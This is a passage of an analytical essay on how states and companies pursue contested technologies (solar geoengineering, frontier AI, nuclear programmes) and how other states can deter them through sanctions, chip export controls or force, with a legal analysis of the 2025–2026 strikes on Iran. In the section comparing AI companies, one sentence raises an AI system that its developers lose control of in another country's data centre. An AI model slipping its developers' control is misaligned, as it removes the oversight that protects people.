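Companies with contested technologies tend to go where the rules are loosest or where nobody is checking. George's earlier company, Planktos, planned in 2007 to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands. When American officials warned that US dumping law might apply, Planktos said it would use a ship under another country's flag. Make Sunsets began its releases in a country without asking anyone's permission and left once the government objected. In the United States, Tennessee banned such releases in 2024 and Florida did so in 2025, but a company can still launch its balloons from another state.

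Swarm's case was a little different. The company took advantage of a launch provider that did not check whether the regulator had granted it a radio licence. India had not decided that satellites too small to track were safe. Stardust fits the pattern least well, because there is no sign that it chose Israel or Delaware for lax rules on geoengineering.

Moving abroad protects a company from its home regulators only if it can do without the country it left. Swarm wanted American customers and the Haida company's boat sailed from Canada, so their home regulators could still act against them. A government can make its rules harder to escape by regulating what its own companies do abroad, or by refusing imports and services from companies that break them. The Seabed Disputes Chamber addressed the problem by holding every sponsoring state to the same standard, but this works only among states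 that have joined the treaty.

### Whether a company could change the climate alone

In 2008 the political scientist David Victor imagined a "Greenfinger", a rich, self-appointed protector of the planet who cools it with his own money. Make Sunsets shows how easy it is to begin. But it needed well over a hundred balloon launches to release 0.1 tons, or less than a kilogram each. A programme that released a million tonnes a year would need more than a billion such balloons annually. It would also have to continue for decades, replacing particles as they fall out of the stratosphere.

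Stardust is well funded but, by its own figures, still far from that scale. The company estimates that expanding manufacturing from 100 tonnes of particles a year to a million would take about seven years, according to paper abstracts reproduced in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials it wants to sprinkle* (Geoengineering News, 2026). Reflecting about 1% of sunlight would take ten million tonnes. At the company's estimate of $5 a kilogram, a million tonnes a year would cost $5 billion annually, excluding flights, which is nearly 70 times what Stardust has raised. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, the physicist David Keith judges that the company's method of dispersing the particles is still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use.

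A very rich owner might pay for all this, but could not hide it. The factories and the aircraft's runways would be on some state's territory, and that state's government could close them. If it let the flights continue for years while its neighbours protested, it could not plead ignorance, and the neighbours would have a claim against it even though the company paid for everything. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. So a company can start alone, but it cannot change the climate for long unless at least one government tolerates it.

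Small releases can still do political damage. Poulin finds that researchers and environmentalists largely oppose Make Sunsets because they think it discredits more responsible research. Mexico's planned prohibition covers scientists as well as companies that sell credits.

### How far AI companies are similar

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also work ahead of any agreement between governments. A company that trains a system for its own customers acts for itself, but if an intelligence agency told it to break into a foreign network with that system, the break-in would be the state's act. The leading developers have written voluntary safety policies, and Talati's complaint about Stardust applies to any part of those policies that outsiders cannot check. Some of these companies' leaders have asked governments to slow the whole field down, much as Stardust says governments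 should decide.

AI companies can release their products without waiting for a government to buy them. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 without needing a licence, and within months people were using it in most of the world. AI companies already operate at a scale that affects other countries, whereas of the two solar geoengineering companies, Make Sunsets has no measurable effect on the climate and Stardust has no system ready to deploy.

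Other governments have a remedy against AI services that they would lack against particles. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a system on the European market, wherever the company is based. These measures protect people from a product sold to them, but they do much less against a system that criminals use from abroad or one that its developers lose control of in another country's data centre.

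An AI company can also take an irreversible step by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves. People everywhere can then copy them, and no government can recall them. By contrast, if a government grounds a fleet of spraying aircraft, the particles already in the air fall out over a year or two. The distinction between a small release, which is easy, and a large operation, which needs a state's tolerance, therefore applies to training an AI system but not to spreading it.

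Training the largest AI models takes big data centres, which are harder to move than balloons and easier to find. A leading developer's home government could therefore stop it more easily than Mexico could have chased Make Sunsets between launch sites. But it may not want to. Mexico gained nothing from the balloons, whereas a government that sees its AI companies as a source of wealth and military strength has reason to protect them from foreign objections. Governments that object would then face opposition from a determined state as well as from the company.

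## What going ahead requires and what other states can withhold

Even a determined state buys some of what its technology needs from abroad, sometimes from the governments that object. Those governments can stop selling to it, close their markets to it or freeze its money, and most of this is lawful. Whether these measures work depends largely on who else can supply the same thing and how badly the state wants the technology.

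### The aircraft nobody has built

In the tropics, particles must reach about 20 kilometres to spread around the world and stay up for a year or two, but most aircraft cannot fly much above 13. Near the poles, the stratosphere starts as low as 7 kilometres, so existing airliners can reach it, but the particles fall out sooner. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* compares releases of three sizes.

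| | One-off stunt | Arctic programme | Planetary programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global cooling** | Negligible | 0.1°C | 1°C |
| **Sulphur dioxide** | 5 tonnes, once | About 2 million tonnes a year | 10–12 million tonnes a year |
| **Aircraft** | One modified business jet | Modified airliners | Hundreds of new, specialised aircraft |
| **Preparation** | Possible today | At least 10 years | At least 20 years |
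| **Cost** | About $30 million | Billions of dollars a year | Tens of billions of dollars a year |

The stunt would attract press coverage but release only about a millionth of the material needed for substantial cooling. The Arctic programme would use its material inefficiently, because a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide released there would cool the planet by about 0.06 degrees, compared with 0.1 degrees for a high-altitude release that covers the globe.

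Estimates of the annual cost differ partly because they assume different amounts of cooling. ECGI's *Cooling the planet on credit* gives perhaps $10–20 billion, close to the Centre for Future Generations' figure, and adds that the technology already exists. The chemistry is well understood, but nobody has built the aircraft, so every figure is an estimate. Design choices could change the cost. Johnston (2022) reports in *Higher-altitude solar geoengineering brings no cost benefit, study predicts* that spraying at 25 kilometres would be less cost-efficient than at 20. Hydrogen sulphide contains nearly twice as much sulphur per tonne as sulphur dioxide, so it could roughly halve the cost of lifting the material, but it is flammable and poisonous.

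The main engineering problem is building an engine that keeps burning in such thin air. Horton and colleagues expect a planetary programme to need between just under a hundred and several hundred aircraft, with more than twice as many engines. Of the ten countries they consider technically capable, only the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany have both a leading airframe maker and a leading engine maker on their lists. Britain and Japan have only engine makers, while Brazil, Canada and India have only airframe makers. If those lists are right, these five countries would have to buy the missing engines or airframes abroad or build a new industry to make them.

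China's position is also weaker than its place on the list suggests. Its new airliner, the C919, flies with engines from an American-French joint venture. In May 2025 the United States suspended exports of those engines, then lifted the suspension in July as part of a trade truce.

A planetary programme also needs airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, because cooling only one hemisphere would shift the tropical rains. Horton and colleagues count six countries that already have access to such bases. Some of this access depends on host governments. China, for example, has helped build infrastructure abroad, but the countries that own the runways could refuse to let the aircraft use them.

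### Cheap to run, expensive to defend

Any large economy can afford $20 billion a year. For a country with an annual output of $4 trillion, about the size of India's, the programme would cost 0.5% of output. If trade and financial sanctions reduced that output by 2%, the country would lose another $80 billion a year, four times what it spends on cooling. Sanctions can also begin when the government orders the aircraft, a decade or two before the programme first affects temperature.

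Horton and colleagues use India to show how other states could apply this pressure. India's drug industry exports medicines worldwide but imports many of its active ingredients from China, which could stop supplying them with little harm to itself. India's armed forces rely on Russian spare parts, and Russia increasingly relies on China. Horton and colleagues conclude that India could almost certainly not go ahead if the United States and China both opposed it. Nielsen (2025) likewise singles out those two countries as strong enough to deploy alone at large scale. Horton and colleagues say it is impossible to know in advance whether either could stop the other.

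Sanctions would also hurt the objecting states through lost trade and higher prices, which they might accept if they expected serious harm from the cooling. *The social costs of solar radiation management* (Bronsther and Xu, 2025) puts the cost of side effects from particles in the stratosphere at between zero and $809 billion a year. That range is too wide to settle whether the cooling would be worthwhile, but a government that believed the upper end would have good reason to spend tens of billions to prevent it.

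CSEi's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* explains that spraying would have to continue for as long as the warming it offsets. The deploying state would therefore need spare parts, insurance and foreign goodwill for decades. Objecting states have the most leverage while the aircraft are still on order, because once the cooling has grown, grounding a large fleet by refusing it engine parts would quickly bring back the suppressed warming, including in their own countries.

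Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports that a large fleet of aircraft would be hard to hide. Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* considers a programme with no fleet, in which environmental groups and other private actors release many small balloons. Objectors could not stop that by refusing to sell aircraft engines. But each balloon carries so little that the programme would need an enormous number of launches, and the country where each launch took place could forbid it.

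### Chips, electricity and people

The most capable AI systems depend on a single scarce input much more than a cooling programme does. Training such a system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

A rough calculation shows why a developer needs more than a few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would therefore need about 20 years, while 2,000 would need about two months. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000, so 2,000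 would cost about $60 million. Almost any government could pay that, but finding a seller is harder. Newer systems have also generally needed far more chips.

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. It relies on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. A government that wants independence would have to reproduce all of these steps. But a finished chip keeps working for years after its maker stops selling, so an export ban limits how fast a country's stock can grow but does little to reduce the stock it already has.

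The data centres are concentrated too. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found about 75% of the computing power in their data in the United States and 15% in China. Their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total and may omit secretive owners. Electricity is harder for other states to withhold because most large countries generate their own. China has fewer chips than the United States but generates more than twice as much electricity.

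Skilled staff are the most mobile input. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Of the top fifth, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, but 47% had earned their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States. The American government could refuse visas to Chinese researchers, but American laboratories would then lose people they depend on, many of whom would probably go to work for the country's main rival.

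### What states may refuse without giving a reason

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. To discourage another country, a government may expel that country's diplomats, cancel aid, refuse visas or forbid its own companies to sell engines there. The other country need not have done anything wrong first, and the government does not have to explain its decision. The main exception is when the government has promised to keep trading with that country, as in the *Nicaragua* case.

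Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban exports to one another, with some exceptions. One exception allows measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security interests. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American restrictions on chips, the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. A WTO panel had held in 2019 that it could at least check whether a government was using the exception in good faith. But the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

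Restrictions become more controversial when a government applies them to other countries' companies. American rules require a licence for some goods that foreign companies make outside the United States with American technology or equipment. The United States also threatens to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they deal with certain sanctioned parties. The European Union regards some American sanctions that apply to foreign companies as contrary to international law, and a 1996 EU law forbids European companies to obey the ones it lists. Many companies obey the American sanctions anyway because losing access to American banks would hurt them more than losing a customer in Iran.

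### When a breach allows more

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful response to another state's breach, meant to make that state comply. For example, a country might suspend landing rights it had promised the other state by treaty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts largely treat as customary law, set the conditions. The other state must first have committed a breach. The injured state must call on it to comply, announce the planned response and offer to negotiate, although the injured state may act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it must end when the other state complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

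Czechoslovakia failed the proportionality test in a dispute over the Danube. Hungary had abandoned a dam that the two countries had agreed by treaty to build together. In 1992 Czechoslovakia went ahead with a version on its own territory and diverted most of the river's water. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was a disproportionate response, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. An objecting state that takes countermeasures has therefore itself broken the law if a court later finds that there was no breach or that the response went too far.

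This risk is smaller with solar geoengineering than with AI. A government that sprayed without an environmental assessment or any notice to the countries likely to suffer would commit a fairly clear breach, so those countries could suspend some of their own obligations towards it. A government breaks no rule by training a more capable AI system than its rivals have. Before suspending any obligations, an objecting state would have to show that the government had failed to take due care against a significant danger abroad. Until then, the objecting state is limited to retorsion, though that is usually enough to stop chip sales.

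Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has not suffered directly may take countermeasures. In the *Nicaragua* case the court rejected the American claim to respond on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours. The commission left the question open in 2001 because it found too little state practice. Since 2022, Western governments have frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves over the invasion of Ukraine, and some lawyers see this as evidence that the law now allows such countermeasures. Others reply that the practice comes mostly from one group of allies. The dispute would matter more if a state mined the seabed and damaged only a remote patch of ocean than after a planetary deployment, when nearly every country could say that its own climate had changed.

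### What sanctions did to nuclear programmes

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of 204 cases since the First World War. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined the data from an earlier edition and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes. He argued that in most of the others, force had decided the outcome, the target had not really conceded, or the case should not have been counted.

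These counts leave out the governments that never did anything to provoke sanctions. Suppose 20 states consider building a bomb, and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five start anyway and face sanctions, and one of them then gives up. Somebody who studies only the sanctioned states will find that sanctions worked in one case out of five, even though the policy stopped 16 of the 20 states.

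Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has helped to reduce the number of new nuclear weapons programmes, though sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that had already started. In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology without full inspections, or that exploded a nuclear device. From then on, leaders who depended on the United States for trade and protection had good reason to expect punishment. Miller predicted that such states would no longer start programmes, and that sanctions would fall mostly on isolated governments with little to lose. A statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American nuclear sanctions supported both predictions.

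South Korea and Taiwan had started nuclear weapons programs before the threat of American sanctions became credible. Both needed American soldiers or weapons more than any import. In 1975 South Korea was buying a plant from France that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. The United States warned that it might withhold loans for a power reactor and that the alliance was at stake, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in the 1970s and again in 1988.

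That dependence also makes Miller's result harder to interpret. A country that relies on American protection has less need for a bomb, so it might hold back even if nobody threatened it. Comparing the years before and after the late 1970s helps, because many of the alliances existed throughout. But more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections in the same period, and a statistical model can only partly separate these influences. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that pressure itself had an effect, because American officials explicitly threatened both and their programmes then stopped.

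A threat is also less credible if the government making it has other priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its uranium enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Congress allowed the aid to resume in 1981, and Pakistan continued to enrich uranium.

Miller expects sanctions to fail against states like North Korea. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on the country in 2006, and by the end of 2017 it had banned exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. The economic damage was severe. The South Korean trade agency KOTRA estimated that North Korea's exports fell by about 86% in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 4%. North Korea still kept its weapons, and the Stockholm International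 Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had around 50 warheads.

Sanctions failed to stop North Korea's weapons program partly because other countries stopped cooperating. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea also found income that customs checks could not block. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025. But even full enforcement might not have worked, because the leaders regard the weapons as protection against being overthrown, and ordinary North Koreans bear most of the hardship.

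Iran shows that sanctions can limit a programme already under way. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and American sanctions discouraged other buyers. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In 2015 it agreed to dismantle about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before. The sanctions were as strong as before, but Iran had less reason to believe that a concession would end them.

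### American controls on chips for China

China had a large AI industry before the United States tried to deny it chips, so it resembles the governments that had already started nuclear programmes. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also restricted the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other main equipment makers, later adopted their own controls.

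Chinese companies found several ways around the rules. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the first limits. The United States stopped their sale to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek later trained its best-known models on about 2,000 of them. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet, which involved no export to China.

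A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop the renting. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate the damage, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. But the forecast fits a 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

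Critics say the controls give China a reason to build the industry that would make it independent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone whose processor was more advanced than many American officials had thought China could make under the controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the type of lithography machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and the Chinese government was aiming for 2028.

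Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, and China had already made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, before the controls, so they cannot have caused that policy. They probably did speed it up, by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Whether the controls benefit the United States depends on whether China loses more ground in AI over the next few years than it gains in chipmaking over the next ten. If a few years' lead in AI turns out to be decisive, the controls may be worthwhile even if China eventually makes all its own chips. Otherwise, the United States will have given up a source of influence for a temporary advantage.

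China has also shown that it can retaliate. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced much wider restrictions on exporting them. Within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce. China suspended most of the new restrictions for a year, and in return the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by businesses already on its lists.

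### When denial deters, delays or fails

The total cost of a programme is a poor guide to how easily others can stop it. Sulphur is cheap and available almost everywhere, so no state could prevent a cooling programme by refusing to sell it. A high-altitude engine may be a modest part of the budget, but only a few countries could supply one. A refusal works best when all the possible suppliers agree to it, because one willing seller can undo it. The supply of advanced lithography machines is easy to control because a single company builds them. Seabed mining has more possible partners, so a company that loses access to one ship or refinery can look for another.

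A threat of denial is most likely to deter a government that has not yet started, depends on the objectors and believes they would carry out the threat. Brazil would fit this description well if it planned to cool the planet. Its aircraft maker, Embraer, sells most of its planes abroad and buys its engines from foreign companies, so objectors could punish the company that would have to build the fleet. Brazil would also face this pressure for at least a decade before its plan produced any cooling.

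Once a capable state has committed itself, withholding what it needs mostly delays it. The value of the delay depends on how the objectors use it. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait to agree on limits, the more chips may spread and supply-chain bottlenecks may loosen. They propose that the United States and China jointly deny chips to any country that tries to build superintelligence. This would be far harder to evade than the present controls, because the two strongest suppliers and customers would be on the same side, but it would require an agreement that the two governments have not made.

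It is much harder to see who could deny chips to the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands control steps in chipmaking that American companies cannot yet replace, so in principle they could stop American AI development more effectively than any court. But Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and the Netherlands relies on the NATO alliance. Writing about solar geoengineering, Horton and colleagues make the related point that a superpower's customers and allies usually have more to lose from a quarrel than it does.

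Denial tends to fail when leaders think their survival depends on the technology, as in North Korea, or when they doubt that giving it up would bring relief from sanctions, as in Iran after 2018. Objecting governments sometimes do better by supplying something instead of withholding it. Horton and colleagues report that a secret American programme of technical help enabled France to move its nuclear tests underground.

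## Stopping a programme by military force

When sanctions and export controls fail to stop a programme, a government that feels threatened by the programme may bomb it. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and then the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and both attacked it again from 28 February 2026. The Security Council approved none of these attacks, so the attackers had to justify them as self-defence.

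### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. Lawyers widely regard the ban as a peremptory rule.

The Security Council can authorise force, as it did in November 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but it has never done so simply to stop a nuclear programme. An article in Just Security, an online forum for security law, points out that the United States did not claim a right to prevent a future threat even when it invaded Iraq over its supposed weapons in 2003. It justified the invasion by accusing Iraq of breaking a ceasefire that the Council had laid down.

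Without the Security Council's authorisation, a state can rely only on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also defend an ally that has suffered such an attack. It must immediately report its actions to the Council. The force must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work, and proportionate to the defensive aim.

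The Charter does not expressly allow a state to strike before it is attacked. Those who think a state may do so usually rely on an older dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show an instant and overwhelming need for self-defence that left "no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this test but claimed to have met it.

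In Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026), Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, describes three current views of when a state may use force in self-defence. Some states, especially in the global South, think a state may use force only after an attack. Others also accept anticipatory self-defence, or force against an attack that is about to happen. Almost nobody accepts preventive self-defence, or force to stop a threat that might arise later, because it would let any state attack whenever it saw a distant danger.

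A strike is anticipatory if it hits missiles that crews are fuelling for an attack their leaders have ordered, and preventive if it hits a plant still under construction that could supply a bomb in two years. Governments often blur the difference by calling both "pre-emptive".

A few governments, including those of Israel, Britain and Australia, read "about to happen" more loosely. They would let a state strike when an enemy intends to attack and is able to, and there will be no later chance to prevent it. The expected date of the attack then matters less, but the state still needs evidence that the enemy has decided to attack.

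### Why building a weapon is not an armed attack

In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found no general limit on armaments and held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. Supplying weapons to rebels in another country was unlawful but was not an armed attack. If giving weapons to people who are already using them is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how building a weapon and keeping it at home could be one. In 1996 the court considered an argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat of force. It did not accept this as a general rule and said the answer depended on what force the owner was threatening to use.

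Treating possession of nuclear weapons as an armed attack would also be unworkable, because India and Pakistan could then each lawfully bomb the other at any time.

This holds even when a state breaks a treaty. If a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty secretly builds a bomb, other states may take countermeasures but may not use force. *Legal Aspects of Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025), from the German peace research institute IFSH, concludes that a state's possible pursuit of nuclear weapons is not an imminent attack. A cooling programme or a large AI training run is even further from an armed attack, because neither need involve a weapon.

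One objection to this rule is that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to follow. A small country might not survive a single explosion, and once its enemy has a bomb, attacking that enemy may be too risky. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen complain that the law expects Israel to wait until a mortal attack is under way or imminent, while the Security Council, which could act earlier, does nothing.

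But even after a country gets a nuclear weapon, other states can usually still stop it from using one, as the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for forty years. In June 2025 Israel told the UN Security Council that it had taken the last opportunity to keep Iran from "acquiring nuclear weapons", which is a claim about Iran's capability, not a planned attack. To meet even the looser test, Israel would have had to show that Iran intended to use the bomb and that nothing else would deter it.

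### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel argued that Iraq would have used it to make nuclear bombs. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections. On 19 June the Security Council, including Israel's closest ally, the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and recognised Iraq's right to redress but imposed no sanctions.

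On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, later concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. This time the UN Security Council did not condemn the attack, and few governments protested.

Other governments' silence about Israel's strike on Syria's al-Kibar reactor is weak evidence that they had come to accept such attacks. Israel did not publicly admit the strike until 2018, and Syria denied that the site was a reactor, so neither made a legal claim for others to answer. Terry Gill, a Dutch professor of military law, makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He allows that other states may sometimes excuse an unlawful strike if negotiation was practically impossible and the attacker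 used no more force than the emergency required. He thinks al-Kibar may have been such a case.

### Two campaigns against Iran

According to American intelligence reports, by early 2025 Iran could have turned its most enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days, but it had not decided to build a warhead and would have needed at least a year to fit one to a ballistic missile. Galbraith (2025) recounts in *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* that the United States and Iran negotiated through the spring without reaching an agreement. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The next day Israel attacked nuclear plants, military sites, commanders and scientists.

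On 22 June the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran. It dropped bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. At Isfahan it hit only above-ground targets, using submarine-launched missiles, reportedly because the tunnels were too deep even for those bombs. It told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel, so its legal case depended on whether Israel's own attack was lawful.

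The second campaign began on 28 February 2026, while the United States and Iran were again negotiating. Its targets went far beyond nuclear plants and included command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. The campaign killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Donald Trump called on Iranians to take over their government. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. According to an early estimate, at least 1,205 civilians were killed in Iran. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April.

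McBrien (2026) reports in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* that the United States claimed both its own right of self-defence and Israel's in a letter to the Security Council on 10 March. The State Department's legal adviser later cited decades of Iranian aggression, including attacks by armed groups that Iran supports, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*.

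### The legal argument over Iran

Charles Dunlap, a retired American general and military lawyer, defends the 2026 strikes in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), arguing that the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran and so did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in January 2020, and militias it backed had attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early 2024. No general peace had ended the conflict. Dunlap adds that the United States has never accepted the court's distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force.

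If past attacks were enough to justify force, however, a state could start a war over them whenever it chose. Marc Weller, an international lawyer, writes in Chatham House's *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal* (2026) that the law permits neither retaliation for past provocations nor force against a state for its general hostility. Shany and Cohen accepted a version of the ongoing-conflict argument for Israel in June 2025, because Iran was deeply involved in its allies' attacks after 7 October 2023. They found it much harder to accept in 2026, because ceasefires had by then ended or sharply reduced the fighting. One of the statements Dunlap relies on, by a former State Department lawyer, was about armed groups, not states.

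Dunlap argues separately that Iran did pose an imminent threat, if one judges imminence by the scale of the possible harm and the chances of preventing it later. He cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who said that within a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it. Iran's air defences were also unusually weak after the June war. That weakness made February a convenient time to attack, but it does not show that the United States had to defend itself then. Weller observes that Israel confirmed planning the operation with the United States for months, which suggests a preventive war.

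Milanovic finds no evidence that Iran intended to attack, and even the broadest reading of imminence requires such an intention. He also thinks that a strike during negotiations was hardly necessary. Hours before the strike, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, had announced that Iran had agreed never to hold material for a bomb. Trump's statements that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants also weakened the American case.

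Dunlap's remaining argument is humanitarian. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over atrocities in Kosovo without the Council's approval, and many people called that war illegal but legitimate. Weller replies that the doctrine of humanitarian intervention is disputed and applies only to an overwhelming, ongoing emergency, but the killings had happened the month before. The doctrine also would not justify removing a government or destroying a nuclear programme. Dunlap accepts that states never turned the idea of a responsibility to protect foreign populations into a right to intervene without the Council's approval.

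The critics have much the better case under current law. Their strongest evidence may be the lawyers who came to agree with them. According to Shany and Cohen, the American scholar Michael Schmitt was open to the possibility that Israel's June 2025 operation was lawful but saw no similar justification in 2026.

Even in a lawful war, not every nuclear site is a lawful target. Attackers must distinguish military from civilian sites and limit civilian harm. The main treaty protection covers only nuclear power stations, not enrichment plants, and it does not bind Israel or the United States. Neither Iran nor the IAEA reported a rise in radiation outside the sites after the June strikes.

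### Whether practice is changing the rule

Governments were united in condemning the attack on Osirak, but their reaction to the attacks on Iran has been less clear. In June 2025 only Israel clearly supported the American strike at the Council's emergency meeting. Galbraith counts Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone among the states that doubted or denied its legality. After 28 February 2026, Canada and Australia quickly backed the operation. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was no time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation did not comply with the norms but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy said it was illegal, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

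Customary law can change when states break a rule and others accept the new practice as law. But only two states have carried out these attacks. Both claimed self-defence, and neither has claimed that every country may bomb a rival's weapons programme. The International Court of Justice held in the *Nicaragua* case that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct under an exception to that rule. Belgium's minister similarly acknowledged the rule when he called the operation justified but admitted that it broke the norms.

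Gill adds that neither silence nor expressions of "understanding" show that a state accepts a new legal right. Because the ban on force is peremptory, nearly all states would have to accept any exception. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to Shany and Cohen, doubts that even the attackers' supporters would want such a right if their own enemies could use it. Shany and Cohen do not recommend a right of self-preservation either, but they fear states will act on one anyway if the Council never deals with threats like Iran.

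The rule has therefore probably not changed, but a state that breaks it now faces weaker consequences, at least if it is powerful and its target has few friends. An objecting government can expect most lawyers to call a preventive strike illegal, but it can be less sure that other governments will act in response.

### How much time an attack buys

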